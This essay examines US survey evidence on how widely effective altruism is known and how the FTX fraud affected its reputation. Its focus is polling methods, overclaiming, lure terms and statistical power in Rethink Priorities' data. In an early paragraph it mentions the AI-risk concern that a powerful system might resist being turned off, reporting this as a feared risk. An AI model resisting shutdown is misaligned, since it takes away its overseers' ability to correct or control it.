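# Survey Evidence on Effective Altruism's Reputation after FTX and on the Wording of AI Risk

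## What happened to effective altruism's name, and how a survey could detect damage

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It grew out of the work of Oxford philosophers, including William MacAskill. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes MacAskill's 2019 definition of EA as a research field and social movement that works out how to "maximize the good with a given unit of resources" and then uses the findings to try to improve the world. Much of this work compares how much it costs different charitable programmes to save one life or add one year of healthy life. The movement mostly favours charities that work on global poverty, factory farming and risks to the long-term future.

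Longtermism, which developed in the same circles, is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) point out in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that its recent defenders all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the far future. If most of the people who will ever live are still unborn, the end of civilisation would be a far greater loss than the deaths it involved. This is why longtermists are interested in existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A permanent dictatorship would qualify even if everyone survived it. The sources of existential risk usually cited are nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology and artificial intelligence.

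In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan summarises the worry about AI as the fear that engineers will build extraordinarily powerful systems before they know how to make them do what people want, and that such a system may resist being turned off. This argument doesn't require longtermism, because a person who expects such a system within thirty years can fear for people now alive. Brennan holds that the dispute is mostly about facts and hardly about philosophy. But the people and money behind AI safety overlap with those behind effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys Americans about effective altruism, classes OpenAI as "EA-related" because of the movement's links with AI safety and because EA principles reportedly motivated some of the company's current or former board members. A listener could therefore distrust the warning about AI because of the movement's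 reputation.

### Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was the movement's best-known follower. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried*, a profile the careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote while he was still considered a success, he met MacAskill in 2013 after a talk on "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to fund other people's good work. He went to the trading firm Jane Street, co-founded the crypto trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and started the exchange FTX in 2019. He talked about his motives in public, saying in a video called "The Most Generous Billionaire" that he had wanted to get rich to give the money to charity, "not because I like money".

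Bankman-Fried's foundation received 1% of FTX's fees. According to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022, which planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion that year on humanity's long-term prospects. MacAskill advised the fund without pay. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) quotes MacAskill's earlier assessment that FTX's success was the "primary update" on the movement's resources.

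In November 2022, customers began to doubt that FTX had enough capital and tried to withdraw billions of dollars. The company filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Fraud caused the collapse, which left customers about $8 billion short, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to figures from the sentencing reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026). Bankman-Fried had assured customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate. At the same time, he had colleagues alter FTX's code so that Alameda could draw on the exchange's funds almost without limit, according to *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York). A jury convicted him on seven counts in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026.

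People inside the movement expected its name to suffer. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of EA's largest funders, wrote that the philosophy had either encouraged the misconduct or supplied "a convenient rationalization" for it. MacAskill wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." Both remarks appear in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022). On the same day, Kahn (2022) wrote in *Fortune* that the meltdown had called the philosophy itself into question. Because these forecasts came from insiders and journalists within days of the event, they are weak evidence of what the public went on to think, though good evidence of alarm.

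### Other reasons to dislike the name

People also criticise effective altruism for reasons unrelated to FTX. In 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They allege that these overlapping ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that the race has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, says that the leaders of this race use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups. Brennan objects that the label treats a loose set of beliefs as a monolith, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.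 *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats the charge against the AI safety movement. People who reject warnings about AI on these grounds could do so even if FTX had never existed.

In September 2026, the name became a partisan target. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that leading figures in the Trump administration had turned on effective altruism. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, describes a post in which an X account linked to the Department of War announced that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Critics of the campaign told *Fortune* that it distracted from growing public concern about AI, according to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, brought Bankman-Fried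 back into the debate to criticize Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On the same day, Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, also linked effective altruism, Bankman-Fried and Anthropic, but from a quite different political position.

A low opinion of effective altruism could thus come from the fraud, the intellectual critique or party loyalty, and a survey that records only the opinion cannot show how much each contributed. All three would count as stigma, which here means responding worse to a person, group or message because of what people associate with it, not because of what it says.

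### Four links

For the FTX scandal to make someone dismiss a warning that people could lose control of AI, that person must have heard of effective altruism, connect it with the scandal, think worse of it as a result, and discount the warning because they associate it with effective altruism. A claim of public damage needs evidence for all four conditions, and each requires its own kind of data.

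A survey of the general population can measure how many people have heard of effective altruism, but it has to check their answers because some respondents tick names they do not know. Rethink Priorities therefore asks those who claim to understand the term to explain it, and includes an invented term on the same list to see how many people claim to know that too.

It is hard to measure how much people associate effective altruism with the FTX scandal. One method is to ask people what effective altruism means and where they first heard of it, then count those who mention FTX unprompted. *Fortnight* posts on the EA Forum, titled *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, gathered such results in 2023. A reader objected that these questions would each miss some people whose opinion had dropped, and suggested that asking directly for concerns or negative opinions would reveal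 more. Another method is to count who recognises both names on a list, but people can recognise both without connecting them. Many who followed the trial as a story about crypto may never have noticed the link to effective altruism.

To show that people think worse of effective altruism because of FTX, researchers need either ratings from before and after November 2022 or an experiment in which randomly chosen respondents read about Bankman-Fried's support for the movement before rating it. The cleanest way to test whether the damage extends to warnings about AI is to show everyone the same warning, attribute it to an effective altruist for half the sample and to nobody in particular for the other half, and compare how worried the two halves are. Experiments that vary only the label, such as Rethink Priorities' tests of names, can measure dislike of a term but not the effect of the scandal.

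The links matter more in combination than individually, because their proportions multiply. In an invented example, 2% of adults know the movement, half of those connect it with FTX, and half of those think worse of it as a result, which leaves 0.5% of adults. Even if all of them switched from supporting AI regulation to opposing it, national support would fall by half a percentage point, less than the margin of error of a poll of several thousand people.

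Damage can also bypass this chain. Journalists, officials and donors are few, but they are far more likely than average to know the movement, and their opinions can affect coverage, policy and funding. The 2023 compilation mentions reports that FTX had left people who work in policy unusually spooked. A national average would barely reflect their reaction. An attack like Strom's also doesn't require readers to know anything about effective altruism beforehand, because the article itself links the fraudster to the AI company.

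### What the survey designs can show

**Weighting.** The people who answer a survey never perfectly match the population. Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey, whose second wave covered about 5,600 US adults from February to April 2025, corrects for this by weighting answers to match the adult population on age, sex, income, race, education, region and party. If graduates make up 50% of a sample but 35% of the population, each graduate's answer counts for 0.7 and each non-graduate's for 1.3. Weighting corrects only for the traits it includes. If people who take surveys also read more news than others of the same age and education, the estimate of how many people have heard of FTX will still be too high.

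In a **between-subjects** experiment, each person sees one version of a text, and researchers compare the groups. In a **within-subjects** experiment, each person rates several versions. The second design needs fewer people because comparing each person's own ratings cancels out differences in temperament. But it also shows respondents what is changing. Someone who rates "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" side by side may notice a contrast that would never have struck them in a newspaper article that used only one of the phrases.

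**Statistical power** is the chance that a study of a given size detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two equal groups, a rule of thumb is that each needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the answers. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per group, a fifth takes 400, and a tenth takes 1,600.

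This limit is severe for effective altruism. If 2% of a sample of 5,600 really know the movement, that is about 110 people, or 55 in each group if half of them know of FTX. A comparison between groups this small can reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation. A smaller drop in esteem could go undetected, so finding no detectable change doesn't show that there was none. Small samples can also make an effect look too large, because a modest effect reaches statistical significance in them only when chance has exaggerated it.

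In the 2025 wave of Pulse, people who knew of both effective altruism and FTX rated the movement lower than people who knew only of the movement. Rethink Priorities offers FTX as a partial explanation, but all the answers come from one moment, so they can't establish that FTX caused the difference. Those who know both names may follow technology news more closely and have seen other criticisms of the movement there, or people who already disliked the movement may have paid more attention to the downfall of its most famous donor.

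Comparing ratings from before and after the collapse solves part of this problem, because the November 2022 bankruptcy cannot have caused dislike that already existed that summer. The comparison is possible because Rethink Priorities had surveyed the US public before the collapse. However, other events in between could also have affected opinion. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* was widely covered that summer, and ChatGPT came out in the same month as the bankruptcy. The set of people who know the movement may also have changed. If thousands of people first heard of it as the philosophy of a fraudster, the average opinion among those aware of it would fall even if nobody changed their mind. Surveying the same people both times would solve this second problem, but not the first.

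Random assignment deals with both, because chance alone decides who reads about FTX and the groups are otherwise alike on average. An experiment of this kind measures the effect of being told. It might show that the story of Bankman-Fried greatly weakens a warning about AI, but it would not show how many people outside the experiment know the story.

### Who collects the data

Most of the figures on effective altruism, including those in the 2023 compilation, come from Rethink Priorities, so agreement between the compilation and Rethink Priorities' own results is not independent confirmation. Rethink Priorities is also an interested party. It describes itself as a "think-and-do tank" that informs "high-impact organizations and funders", posts its results on the movement's own forum, and surveys the movement's members. In its 2025 report, it discussed which groups of Americans might be "untapped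 potential" for the community.

Rethink Priorities' ties to the movement are a reason to look closely at the steps that involve judgement, but not to think its numbers are false. Its researchers decide which explanations of effective altruism count as real knowledge, and they wrote the description that people new to the idea rate, which is friendly and leaves out Bankman-Fried. But Rethink Priorities publishes its question wording and the criteria for its awareness estimates, and it has reported many findings unwelcome to the movement, from lost trust in its leaders to a small drop in how outsiders receive its ideas. Its most robust finding, that hardly anyone has heard of effective altruism, is humbling for the movement but reassuring about the scandal, so it isn't obvious which way an interested pollster would lean. A repeat by a pollster with no ties to the movement would settle more than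 further argument about motives. It would also update the results, since the 2025 wave closed more than a year before the administration's attacks began.

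## How many people have heard of effective altruism

YouGov (2023), a commercial polling company with no ties to the movement, reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism in October 2023. In the same month, Rethink Priorities estimated that about 3% had really heard of it, or about 1% by a stricter standard. Among roughly 260 million American adults, the difference between 22% and 1% is about 55 million people.

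Most of the gap between the YouGov and Rethink Priorities estimates arises because YouGov accepted a "yes" from people asked whether they had heard of effective altruism, while Rethink Priorities also asked those who said yes to explain what it was.

### From ticking a term to explaining it

Rethink Priorities developed its procedure for measuring awareness of effective altruism in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed, with a survey of 6,130 US adults. According to *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, the difficulty is that people say they have heard of terms they haven't. Few do so deliberately. Most don't want to look ignorant, and they assume they have heard a phrase if it sounds familiar.

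The questionnaire begins with a long list of terms and asks respondents to tick those they have heard of. In 2022, effective altruism appeared among 19 unrelated items, such as molecular gastronomy and verisimilitude, which hid the survey's topic. The question didn't describe effective altruism as a philosophy or a social movement, since respondents could have used that hint to make up a plausible definition later. The share of respondents who tick the term is called its claimed awareness.

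A lure item is an invented entry on a list of terms shown to respondents. In Pulse, which began in 2024, the lure is "Globally neutral advocacy". Like "effective altruism", it combines familiar words, and a reader can guess what they might mean together. The researchers' 2022 list had no outright fake because they feared one would make respondents suspicious and send them to a search engine. It did include "gastronomic realism", which almost nobody can have come across, and the survey ended with a list of invented people. About 5% of respondents claimed to know at least one, and the researchers dropped those respondents from the analysis.

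People who tick effective altruism as a term they have heard of then rate how well they understand it. In Pulse, those who claim at least a basic understanding also explain the term briefly in their own words.

Coders sort these explanations by how confident they are that the respondent has heard of the movement. An answer meets the **stringent** standard if it unambiguously mentions a core idea, such as doing the most good possible through donations or a career, or if it refers to a person or scandal connected with the movement. It meets the **permissive** standard if it refers to such ideas even vaguely. The permissive total includes the stringent answers, so 2% permissive and 1% stringent means 2% of adults in total, not 3%. Neither standard measures how well someone understands effective altruism, so a respondent who wrote only that it was the philosophy of the man who ran FTX would meet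 the stringent standard.

The name "effective altruism" nearly defines itself, which makes the coders' work harder. Many respondents in 2022 wrote that it meant finding effective ways to help others, and plenty of them admitted that they had worked this out from the two words. Such guesses can pass the permissive standard. The stringent standard is harder to meet by guessing but easy to meet with a search engine. In the 2022 data, 10.4% of those who met the stringent standard claimed to know gastronomic realism, compared with only 2.8% of the whole sample, and Rethink Priorities suspected that some habitual overclaimers had looked up effective altruism before explaining it. Other errors make the figures too low, since a person who once read an article about the movement and forgot its point will fail both standards. On balance, the researchers expected their figures to be too high.

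Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the full report on the 2024 wave, describes a stricter procedure, in which coders reject definitions that respondents have copied or lightly reworded from elsewhere. A trained person and an AI model, Claude Sonnet, both apply the criteria, and researchers review any disagreements. Respondents come from CloudResearch's online panels of volunteers and don't learn the topic until they enter the survey. Of the 8,034 people who began the 2024 questionnaire, 4,890 remained after researchers removed those who quit early, failed attention checks, looked like bots or duplicates, repeatedly missed items that nearly everyone knows, or repeatedly ticked fake ones. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker aligned with effective altruism, helped fund the work.

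To turn the answers into national estimates, the researchers model how awareness varies with education, age and the other traits used in weighting. They then apply the model to every combination of traits and average the results, weighted by how common each combination is among US adults. The estimate for effective altruism is based on very few positive answers. In a discussion under *Pulse 2024*, the version of the report for the movement's forum, the researchers reported 39 answers that met the stringent standard and 34 that met only the permissive one. A few dozen extra respondents from one unusually well-informed group could have raised the estimate by half.

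Rethink Priorities has published figures from four surveys. The October 2023 figures come from its reply to YouGov, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* (2023).

| Fieldwork | US adults | Claimed | Permissive | Stringent | Claimed "Globally neutral advocacy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% | not on the list |
| October 2023 | 1,300, split between two question formats | 16% | 3% | about 1% | over 12% |
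| July to September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% | 8% |
| February to April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% or less | 8% |

### YouGov's 22%

In October 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens, "Are you familiar with effective altruism?" and 22% said yes, 61% said no and 17% weren't sure. When YouGov asked the same question a week after FTX's bankruptcy, for *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022), 28% said yes. That earlier poll didn't define effective altruism until the next question, which asked whether people approved of it, and it didn't check whether those who said yes knew what it was.

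Rethink Priorities replied that the 22% figure was "exceptionally unlikely to be true". The figure was close to the 19% who had claimed awareness in April 2022, most of whom could not explain the term. The October 2023 survey gave no sign that FTX had made effective altruism far better known since then. In that survey, 16% claimed awareness (error range 13.0% to 20.4%), which fell to 3% (1.7% to 4.4%) after written answers were taken into account. Some respondents seemed to be thinking of reciprocal altruism, the biologists' term for animals helping others and getting help in return.

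The researchers also showed a separate group the term with its definition, then asked whether they had already known the term, the ideas, both or neither. About 15% said they had known at least the term, but only 5% said they had known both. About two thirds of those who said they knew the term therefore said they had not known the ideas. This result matters because it didn't require the researchers to code any answers.

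Rethink Priorities makes the stronger case. One American in eight claims to know a phrase that its researchers invented, so pollsters can't take the 22% figure at face value. YouGov's two polls also support this view. If they measured real familiarity, the share of Americans who knew of effective altruism fell by about six points during a year when its most famous follower was constantly in the news. Overclaiming and sampling error, which is about four points either way in each poll, are a more believable explanation.

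Two organisations with different panels, one of them YouGov, independently found that roughly a fifth or a sixth of Americans say they know the term. No pollster outside the movement appears to have repeated the harder test of asking a national sample to explain it.

### Correcting the claims with the invented term

A lure item offers a way to estimate real awareness without relying on anyone's coding. Suppose that everybody who knows effective altruism ticks it, and that a fraction *f* of the people who don't know it tick it anyway. If *t* is the share who really know it, the share *c* who claim to is

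*c* = *t* + (1 − *t*)*f*, which gives *t* = (*c* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

In 2025, *c* was 12%. Using the 8% who claimed to have heard of "Globally neutral advocacy" as *f* gives *t* = 0.04 / 0.92, or about 4.3%. Plain subtraction gives 4%. Both figures are at least twice the 1–2% that Rethink Priorities estimated from written answers.

The most likely reason is that more people falsely claim to have heard of effective altruism than of the invented phrase. The correction uses the same false-claim rate, *f*, for both, and small changes in *f* change the result a lot. If *f* is 10% instead of 8%, estimated real awareness falls to 2.2%, and at 11% it falls to 1.1%, which is in line with the written answers.

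Other items on the 2025 list show how much the rate can vary. Only 5% claimed to know longtermism, so the same correction would put real awareness at about minus 3%, which is impossible. For "effective giving", which 21% claimed to know, the correction would give 14%, but Rethink Priorities suspects that most of these people simply took the phrase to mean giving that is effective. The lure evidently overstates bluffing for an odd word like "longtermism" and understates it for a phrase made of plain, pleasant words, such as "effective altruism".

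Forgetting accounts for some of the gap as well. Someone who heard the term in a podcast and retained nothing has heard of effective altruism but can't explain it. The 4% may therefore be closer to the share of people who have ever come across the movement, and the 1–2% closer to the share who could say anything recognisable about it. The smaller number is more useful for assessing the damage from FTX. Someone who remembered only that effective altruism had something to do with Bankman-Fried would still pass the stringent standard, so the people the coders exclude remember little about the movement that could count against a warning about AI.

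### Whether awareness has fallen since 2022

Permissive awareness dropped from 6.7% in April 2022 to 2% or less in the summer of 2024. The drop is too large to be sampling error, and changes in the surveys explain it better than a real decline in awareness. It would be strange if most of the Americans who knew of the movement had forgotten it during two years that included MacAskill's book tour, the collapse of FTX and Bankman-Fried's trial.

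The 2022 respondents came from a different recruitment platform, Prolific, and they recognised several other names more often too. In 2022, 20% claimed to have heard of Sam Harris, a podcaster and author who has promoted effective altruism, against 12% in 2025. That fall of two fifths is about as steep as the fall in claims to know effective altruism, though Harris did not obviously become less well known in those three years. Recognition of GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, fell from 7.8% to 6%. Open Philanthropy was an exception, staying at about 4%.

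The share who claimed to know effective altruism fell from 16% in October 2023 to 12% in 2024, and the share who claimed to know the invented phrase fell by about as much. The formula above gives a real awareness of between 4% and 5% in both years. Pulse's practice of excluding people who repeatedly tick fake items would itself lower both shares, even if public knowledge stayed the same.

Less bluffing can't be the whole explanation, because it should have raised the share of people ticking effective altruism who met the permissive standard. That share fell from about a third in 2022 to at most a sixth in 2024, which suggests that the coders had become stricter, particularly about copied definitions, or that the new panel contained fewer people who knew the movement.

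In 2022 everyone who ticked the term had to explain it, whereas in Pulse only those who claim a basic understanding do. This change matters little, since the researchers calculated the 2022 results under both rules and got nearly identical figures.

The 2022 estimates were thus probably too high. The researchers suspected this at the time and suggested that even the stringent 2.6% might really be about 2%. Recoding the old answers under the Pulse rules would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the coders. Until somebody does that, the series can't show whether awareness rose or fell slightly across the FTX collapse. The switch of method would have hidden a real rise from 1% to 1.5% after November 2022, for example. A large rise is much harder to reconcile with the data, and *Pulse 2024* found no reliable increase since the crash. The two Pulse waves, which share a method,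 don't differ reliably either.

Even 1% may look high, since it amounts to about 2.6 million adults. A sceptical reader of the 2022 results suggested 0.1%, because the public knows little about almost everything and only thousands of people take part in the movement's forum. The researchers replied that 0.1% would mean only about 50 Americans had heard of effective altruism for every moderately involved effective altruist. They thought that far more than 50 people hear of the movement for each one who gets involved.

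### Bankman-Fried is better known than the movement

Pulse asks about people and organisations in the same way as it asks about terms. The following shares of US adults claimed to have heard of each in early 2025:

| Name | Claimed awareness |
|---|---|
| Doctors Without Borders | 63% |
| OpenAI | 62% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | 18% |
| FTX | 16% |
| Effective altruism | 12% |
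| "Globally neutral advocacy" (invented) | 8% |
| GiveWell | 6% |
| Longtermism | 5% |
| William MacAskill; Nick Bostrom | about 1–2% each |
| An invented person | about 1–2% |

Survey respondents are no more likely to say they have heard of MacAskill or Bostrom, the philosopher most closely associated with the idea of existential risk, than of a made-up person, who was called "Jim Spacer" in 2024. Survey data of this kind can't distinguish public awareness of either man, or of longtermism, from zero.

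The 20% figure for Bankman-Fried is more reliable than the 12% for effective altruism. Only about 2% of people claim to know an invented person, compared with 8% for the invented term, because a name contains no familiar words from which to guess a meaning. However, people can still confuse similar names. When readers of *Pulse 2024* wondered why so many people recognized The Humane League, an animal-welfare group, the researchers agreed that people were probably confusing it with the Humane Society.

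Awareness of FTX fell three percentage points between Pulse's 2024 and 2025 waves, and awareness of Bankman-Fried fell about two, though the evidence for his decline is weaker. YouGov's figures are far higher. In November 2022, 59% of Americans said they had heard at least "a little" about the recent bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and in October 2023 about half said the same of Bankman-Fried's trial. But both questions described the event, and the figures include people who had heard only "a little" about it. The gap between these figures and Pulse's 16% therefore doesn't show that three quarters of those who knew about FTX have forgotten it.

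Far more people recognise Sam Bankman-Fried's name than can describe effective altruism, the philosophy he professed. This limits how much the scandal could damage the movement's public reputation. Even if everyone who can describe effective altruism has also heard of him, they make up at most about a tenth of the people who recognise his name.

### Who has heard of it

Awareness of effective altruism rises sharply with education. In the 2022 survey, 11.7% of people with a graduate degree met the permissive standard, compared with 9.2% of college graduates and 3.7% of people who had finished only high school. Awareness also rose with income, even among people with similar education. These percentages are probably inflated, like the survey's other estimates, but the differences between groups hardly changed when the researchers excluded people who claimed to know gastronomic realism. The Pulse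 waves show the same patterns for education and income.

In 2025, men were two to three times as likely as women to have heard of effective altruism. Awareness peaked between the ages of 25 and 45 and was lowest among people over 65. In 2022, 18- to 24-year-olds were somewhat less likely to have heard of it than 25- to 44-year-olds. The median age was 37 among Americans who had heard of the movement and 27 among its American members, so young people apparently join more readily once they hear of it.

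In 2022, 4.3% of Republicans met the permissive standard, compared with 7.2% of Democrats and 7.7% of independents. By early 2025, Rethink Priorities found that the differences in awareness between parties had narrowed slightly. Most Republicans who have since heard the Trump administration attack effective altruism had probably never heard of it before.

Awareness is much higher at elite universities. In the 2025 wave, people who had attended one of a selected set of elite universities were more likely to know of the movement than people who had attended other universities. *Pulse 2024* mentions separate work suggesting that awareness across elite US universities could average over 10%. Before FTX collapsed, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 938 New York University students for *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet* and asked those who claimed to know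 effective altruism to explain it. About 41% claimed awareness, but only 7.4% gave an explanation that clearly showed it. Another 10.6% might have heard of the movement, but their definitions weren't accurate enough to tell.

Rethink Priorities compared this result with its own 2022 estimates for students at the 50 top-ranked US universities, which were 7.9% under a permissive standard and 4.1% under a stringent one, and judged the two surveys broadly in line. However, it treated 10.6% as the New York total under a permissive standard, when that figure excluded the 7.4% in the first group. Together the two groups make up 18%, more than twice the permissive estimate for the top 50. The true share at New York University could well be lower, because Caviola's team accepted vaguer answers into the second group and students interested in effective altruism may have been more eager to fill in a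 questionnaire about student values.

Whatever the exact number, awareness on such campuses seems to be several times the national average.

### Other countries and other names

All of these figures describe the United States. There appear to be no published results from a comparable national survey in another country. Organisers in the Netherlands commissioned Dutch research after seeing in Pulse how few Americans knew of the movement, to find out whether the same was true there. American rates are a poor guide to other countries because the movement began in Oxford and the FTX trial took place in New York.

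There also appears to be no poll on the word TESCREAL. The acronym is unlikely to be better known than longtermism, which fewer people said they had heard of than a made-up phrase. Low recognition of the acronym wouldn't show how far the criticism behind it has spread, because people can share the criticism without knowing the word.

Rethink Priorities has planned a third wave of Pulse, but no awareness figures from it appear to be public. The stringent standard covers references to controversies, so coders would also count future respondents who knew effective altruism only as something the administration had denounced. Any rise in awareness after September 2026 could therefore come largely from people whose first impression was hostile.

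## What people who know effective altruism think of it, and the effect of FTX

In every survey since FTX collapsed, more Americans who know effective altruism have liked it than disliked it. Those who also know of FTX rate effective altruism lower, but the surveys reach so few people who know the movement that it is hard to tell how much lower, or whether FTX is the reason.

### Before and after the collapse

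Rethink Priorities surveyed the US public about effective altruism before and after FTX collapsed in November 2022. In February and March 2023, it also surveyed more educated and better-informed groups. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports that attitudes among people aware of the movement stayed positive and "actually maybe increased". Attitudes were 1.5 standard deviations lower (*d* = −1.5) among people who had also heard of FTX, with "large uncertainty".

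A gap of 1.5 standard deviations would be very large. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who knew both names rated the movement lower than about 93% of the people who knew only the movement did. The compilation omits the group sizes. With a hypothetical ten people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to −2.5, so the true gap could be anywhere from moderate to extremely large.

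Opinion of effective altruism held steady overall, even though people who knew of FTX thought much worse of the movement. The simplest explanation is that few people had heard of both. Suppose that hearing of FTX lowered a person's opinion by the full 1.5 standard deviations. If a tenth of the people aware of effective altruism had heard of FTX, the average would fall by 0.15, too small a drop for a survey of this kind to detect. If half had, it would fall by 0.75, which would be much harder to miss. The compilation gives the same explanation. According to it, most people aren't familiar with both, and opinion may well have worsened among those who are.

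The possible rise deserves less weight. MacAskill's publicity tour in the summer of 2022 could have introduced the movement to people inclined to like it, which would raise the average and hide a fall among those who already knew it. This comparison is the only one that spans the collapse, and it has the least published detail. Rethink Priorities announced in 2022 that it would report how positive or negative people's impressions were, but the compilation gives only the direction of the change, not the ratings.

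### The 73 people in Pulse 2024

In October 2023, as Bankman-Fried's trial began, *How has FTX’s collapse impacted EA?* (2023) argued against taking reassurance from these surveys, which it said had found little damage among outsiders mainly because so few of them knew the movement. It predicted that the trial and the coming books and films would lead many more people to learn of effective altruism through a fraud.

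Rethink Priorities ran the first wave of Pulse about nine months after the conviction, so it partly tests the prediction. Awareness had not detectably risen. Among people who met the stringent standard for having heard of effective altruism, 51% felt positive about it and 38% negative. Under the permissive standard, 70% felt positive and 22% negative.

A reader of *Pulse 2024* asked why the report hadn't pointed out that people seem to like effective altruism less the more they know about it. The researchers replied that the two standards don't measure knowledge, and that the stringent group includes everyone who mentioned FTX. Nine people mentioned FTX in their explanations, and all nine had a negative view of the movement.

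If the published percentages are simple proportions of the 39 stringent respondents and the 34 who met only the permissive standard, the numbers of people behind them must be roughly these:

| Respondents in 2024 | Number | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringent, mentioned FTX | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Stringent, did not mention FTX | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| Permissive only | 34 | 31 | 1 |
| All | 73 | 51 | 16 |

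The reconstruction is consistent with the researchers' statement that the nine made up more than half of the people who felt negative. It also explains most of the contrast the reader noticed. Without the nine, the stringent group would be two thirds positive and one fifth negative.

About 31 of the 34 people in the permissive-only group were positive about effective altruism, which is suspiciously high. Some of them had probably guessed what the term meant and were rating the idea of helping people effectively, which is hard to dislike. The 70% positive figure for the permissive group as a whole is therefore probably too high as an estimate of opinion among people who know effective altruism. The same problem affects YouGov's October 2023 finding that 81% of those who said they were familiar with effective altruism approved of it.

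The figures without the nine do not show what people would think if FTX had never failed, though. Without the scandal, some of the nine might never have heard of effective altruism, and would have had no opinion of it. Others may have disliked it already. In its full report on the 2024 wave, Rethink Priorities suggests that such people may simply have appreciated having a concrete example to point to.

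### Whether more people came to link the movement with FTX

According to the 2023 compilation, about 1% of the people aware of effective altruism mentioned FTX. In 2024, 9 of the 73 people judged aware (12%) did. The difference is too large to be due to chance, because at a rate of 1%, the probability of nine mentions among 73 people is below one in a million.

One explanation is that the association grew between the two sets of surveys, when Bankman-Fried's trial, conviction and 25-year sentence were in the news and many of the reports described his philosophy.

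The other explanation is that the percentages have different denominators. The compilation doesn't specify which standard of awareness its 99% refers to. If it counted everyone who claimed to have heard of effective altruism, the comparable group in 2024 is the 12% of respondents who claimed awareness, or about 590 people. The nine who mentioned FTX are 1.5% of that group, so the share who did not mention it would be about 98.5%, almost the same as the earlier 99%.

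The denominator probably explains most of the gap, because other evidence shows that people had connected effective altruism with FTX well before the trial. In a survey of university students that ran from November 2022, the month of the bankruptcy, to February 2023, 13 of the 233 who had encountered effective altruism (5.6%) brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried, which is far above 1%.

Search data suggest the same. *How has FTX’s collapse impacted EA?* compared the searches Google listed as most related to "effective altruism" before and after the collapse. In the first three months of 2022, one of the 19 was clearly negative ("effective altruism criticism"). In the summer of 2023, eight of 19 were, including "effective altruism cult", and four of the eight concerned FTX. Google's list ranks searches but doesn't show how many people made them, and someone who looks up "sbf effective altruism"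 may be curious rather than hostile. Still, people interested enough to search for the movement were coming across the scandal months before the case went to trial.

There may still have been some growth after the trial. Rethink Priorities could find out by counting the 2023 answers again under the rules it used in 2024.

Both counts miss people who know about the connection but don't mention it. The 2025 wave gives an idea of how many there are. When a reader asked what share of those with negative views had heard of FTX, the researchers said it was the majority under the permissive standard. But recognising FTX on a list is a much weaker sign than naming it unprompted, since 16% of all adults claim to recognise it.

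### What so few respondents can reveal

Opinion of effective altruism among people who knew it appeared to recover in the second wave of Pulse, in early 2025. Depending on the standard, 65% to 70% of them felt positive about it and 20% to 28% felt negative. Under the stringent standard, the positive share had risen by at least 14 points since the previous summer, and the negative share had fallen by at least 10.

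Jamie E and Moss (2025), in *Wave 2 of Pulse*, report no reliable change in opinion under either the stringent standard (*p* = .55) or the permissive one (*p* = .28). Differences this large would often turn up by chance even if opinion had not changed. The estimated ratings also rose slightly in one group and fell slightly in the other.

The arithmetic shows how weak the data are. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is

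1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Among 39 people, 38% were negative, with a margin of error of 15 points, so the true figure could be between 23% and 53%. The 22% among all 73 has a margin of about 9.5 points. Both margins are too small because the formula assumes random sampling, which Pulse doesn't use.

Comparing two groups is harder still, as both of them contribute error. The smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

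2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *n* is the size of each group. For two groups of 40 with about 40% negative, that comes to 31 points. If the negative share had doubled from 20% to 40% after some event, a pair of surveys like these would more likely than not have missed it. The 2025 wave therefore rules out neither a substantial recovery nor a substantial decline.
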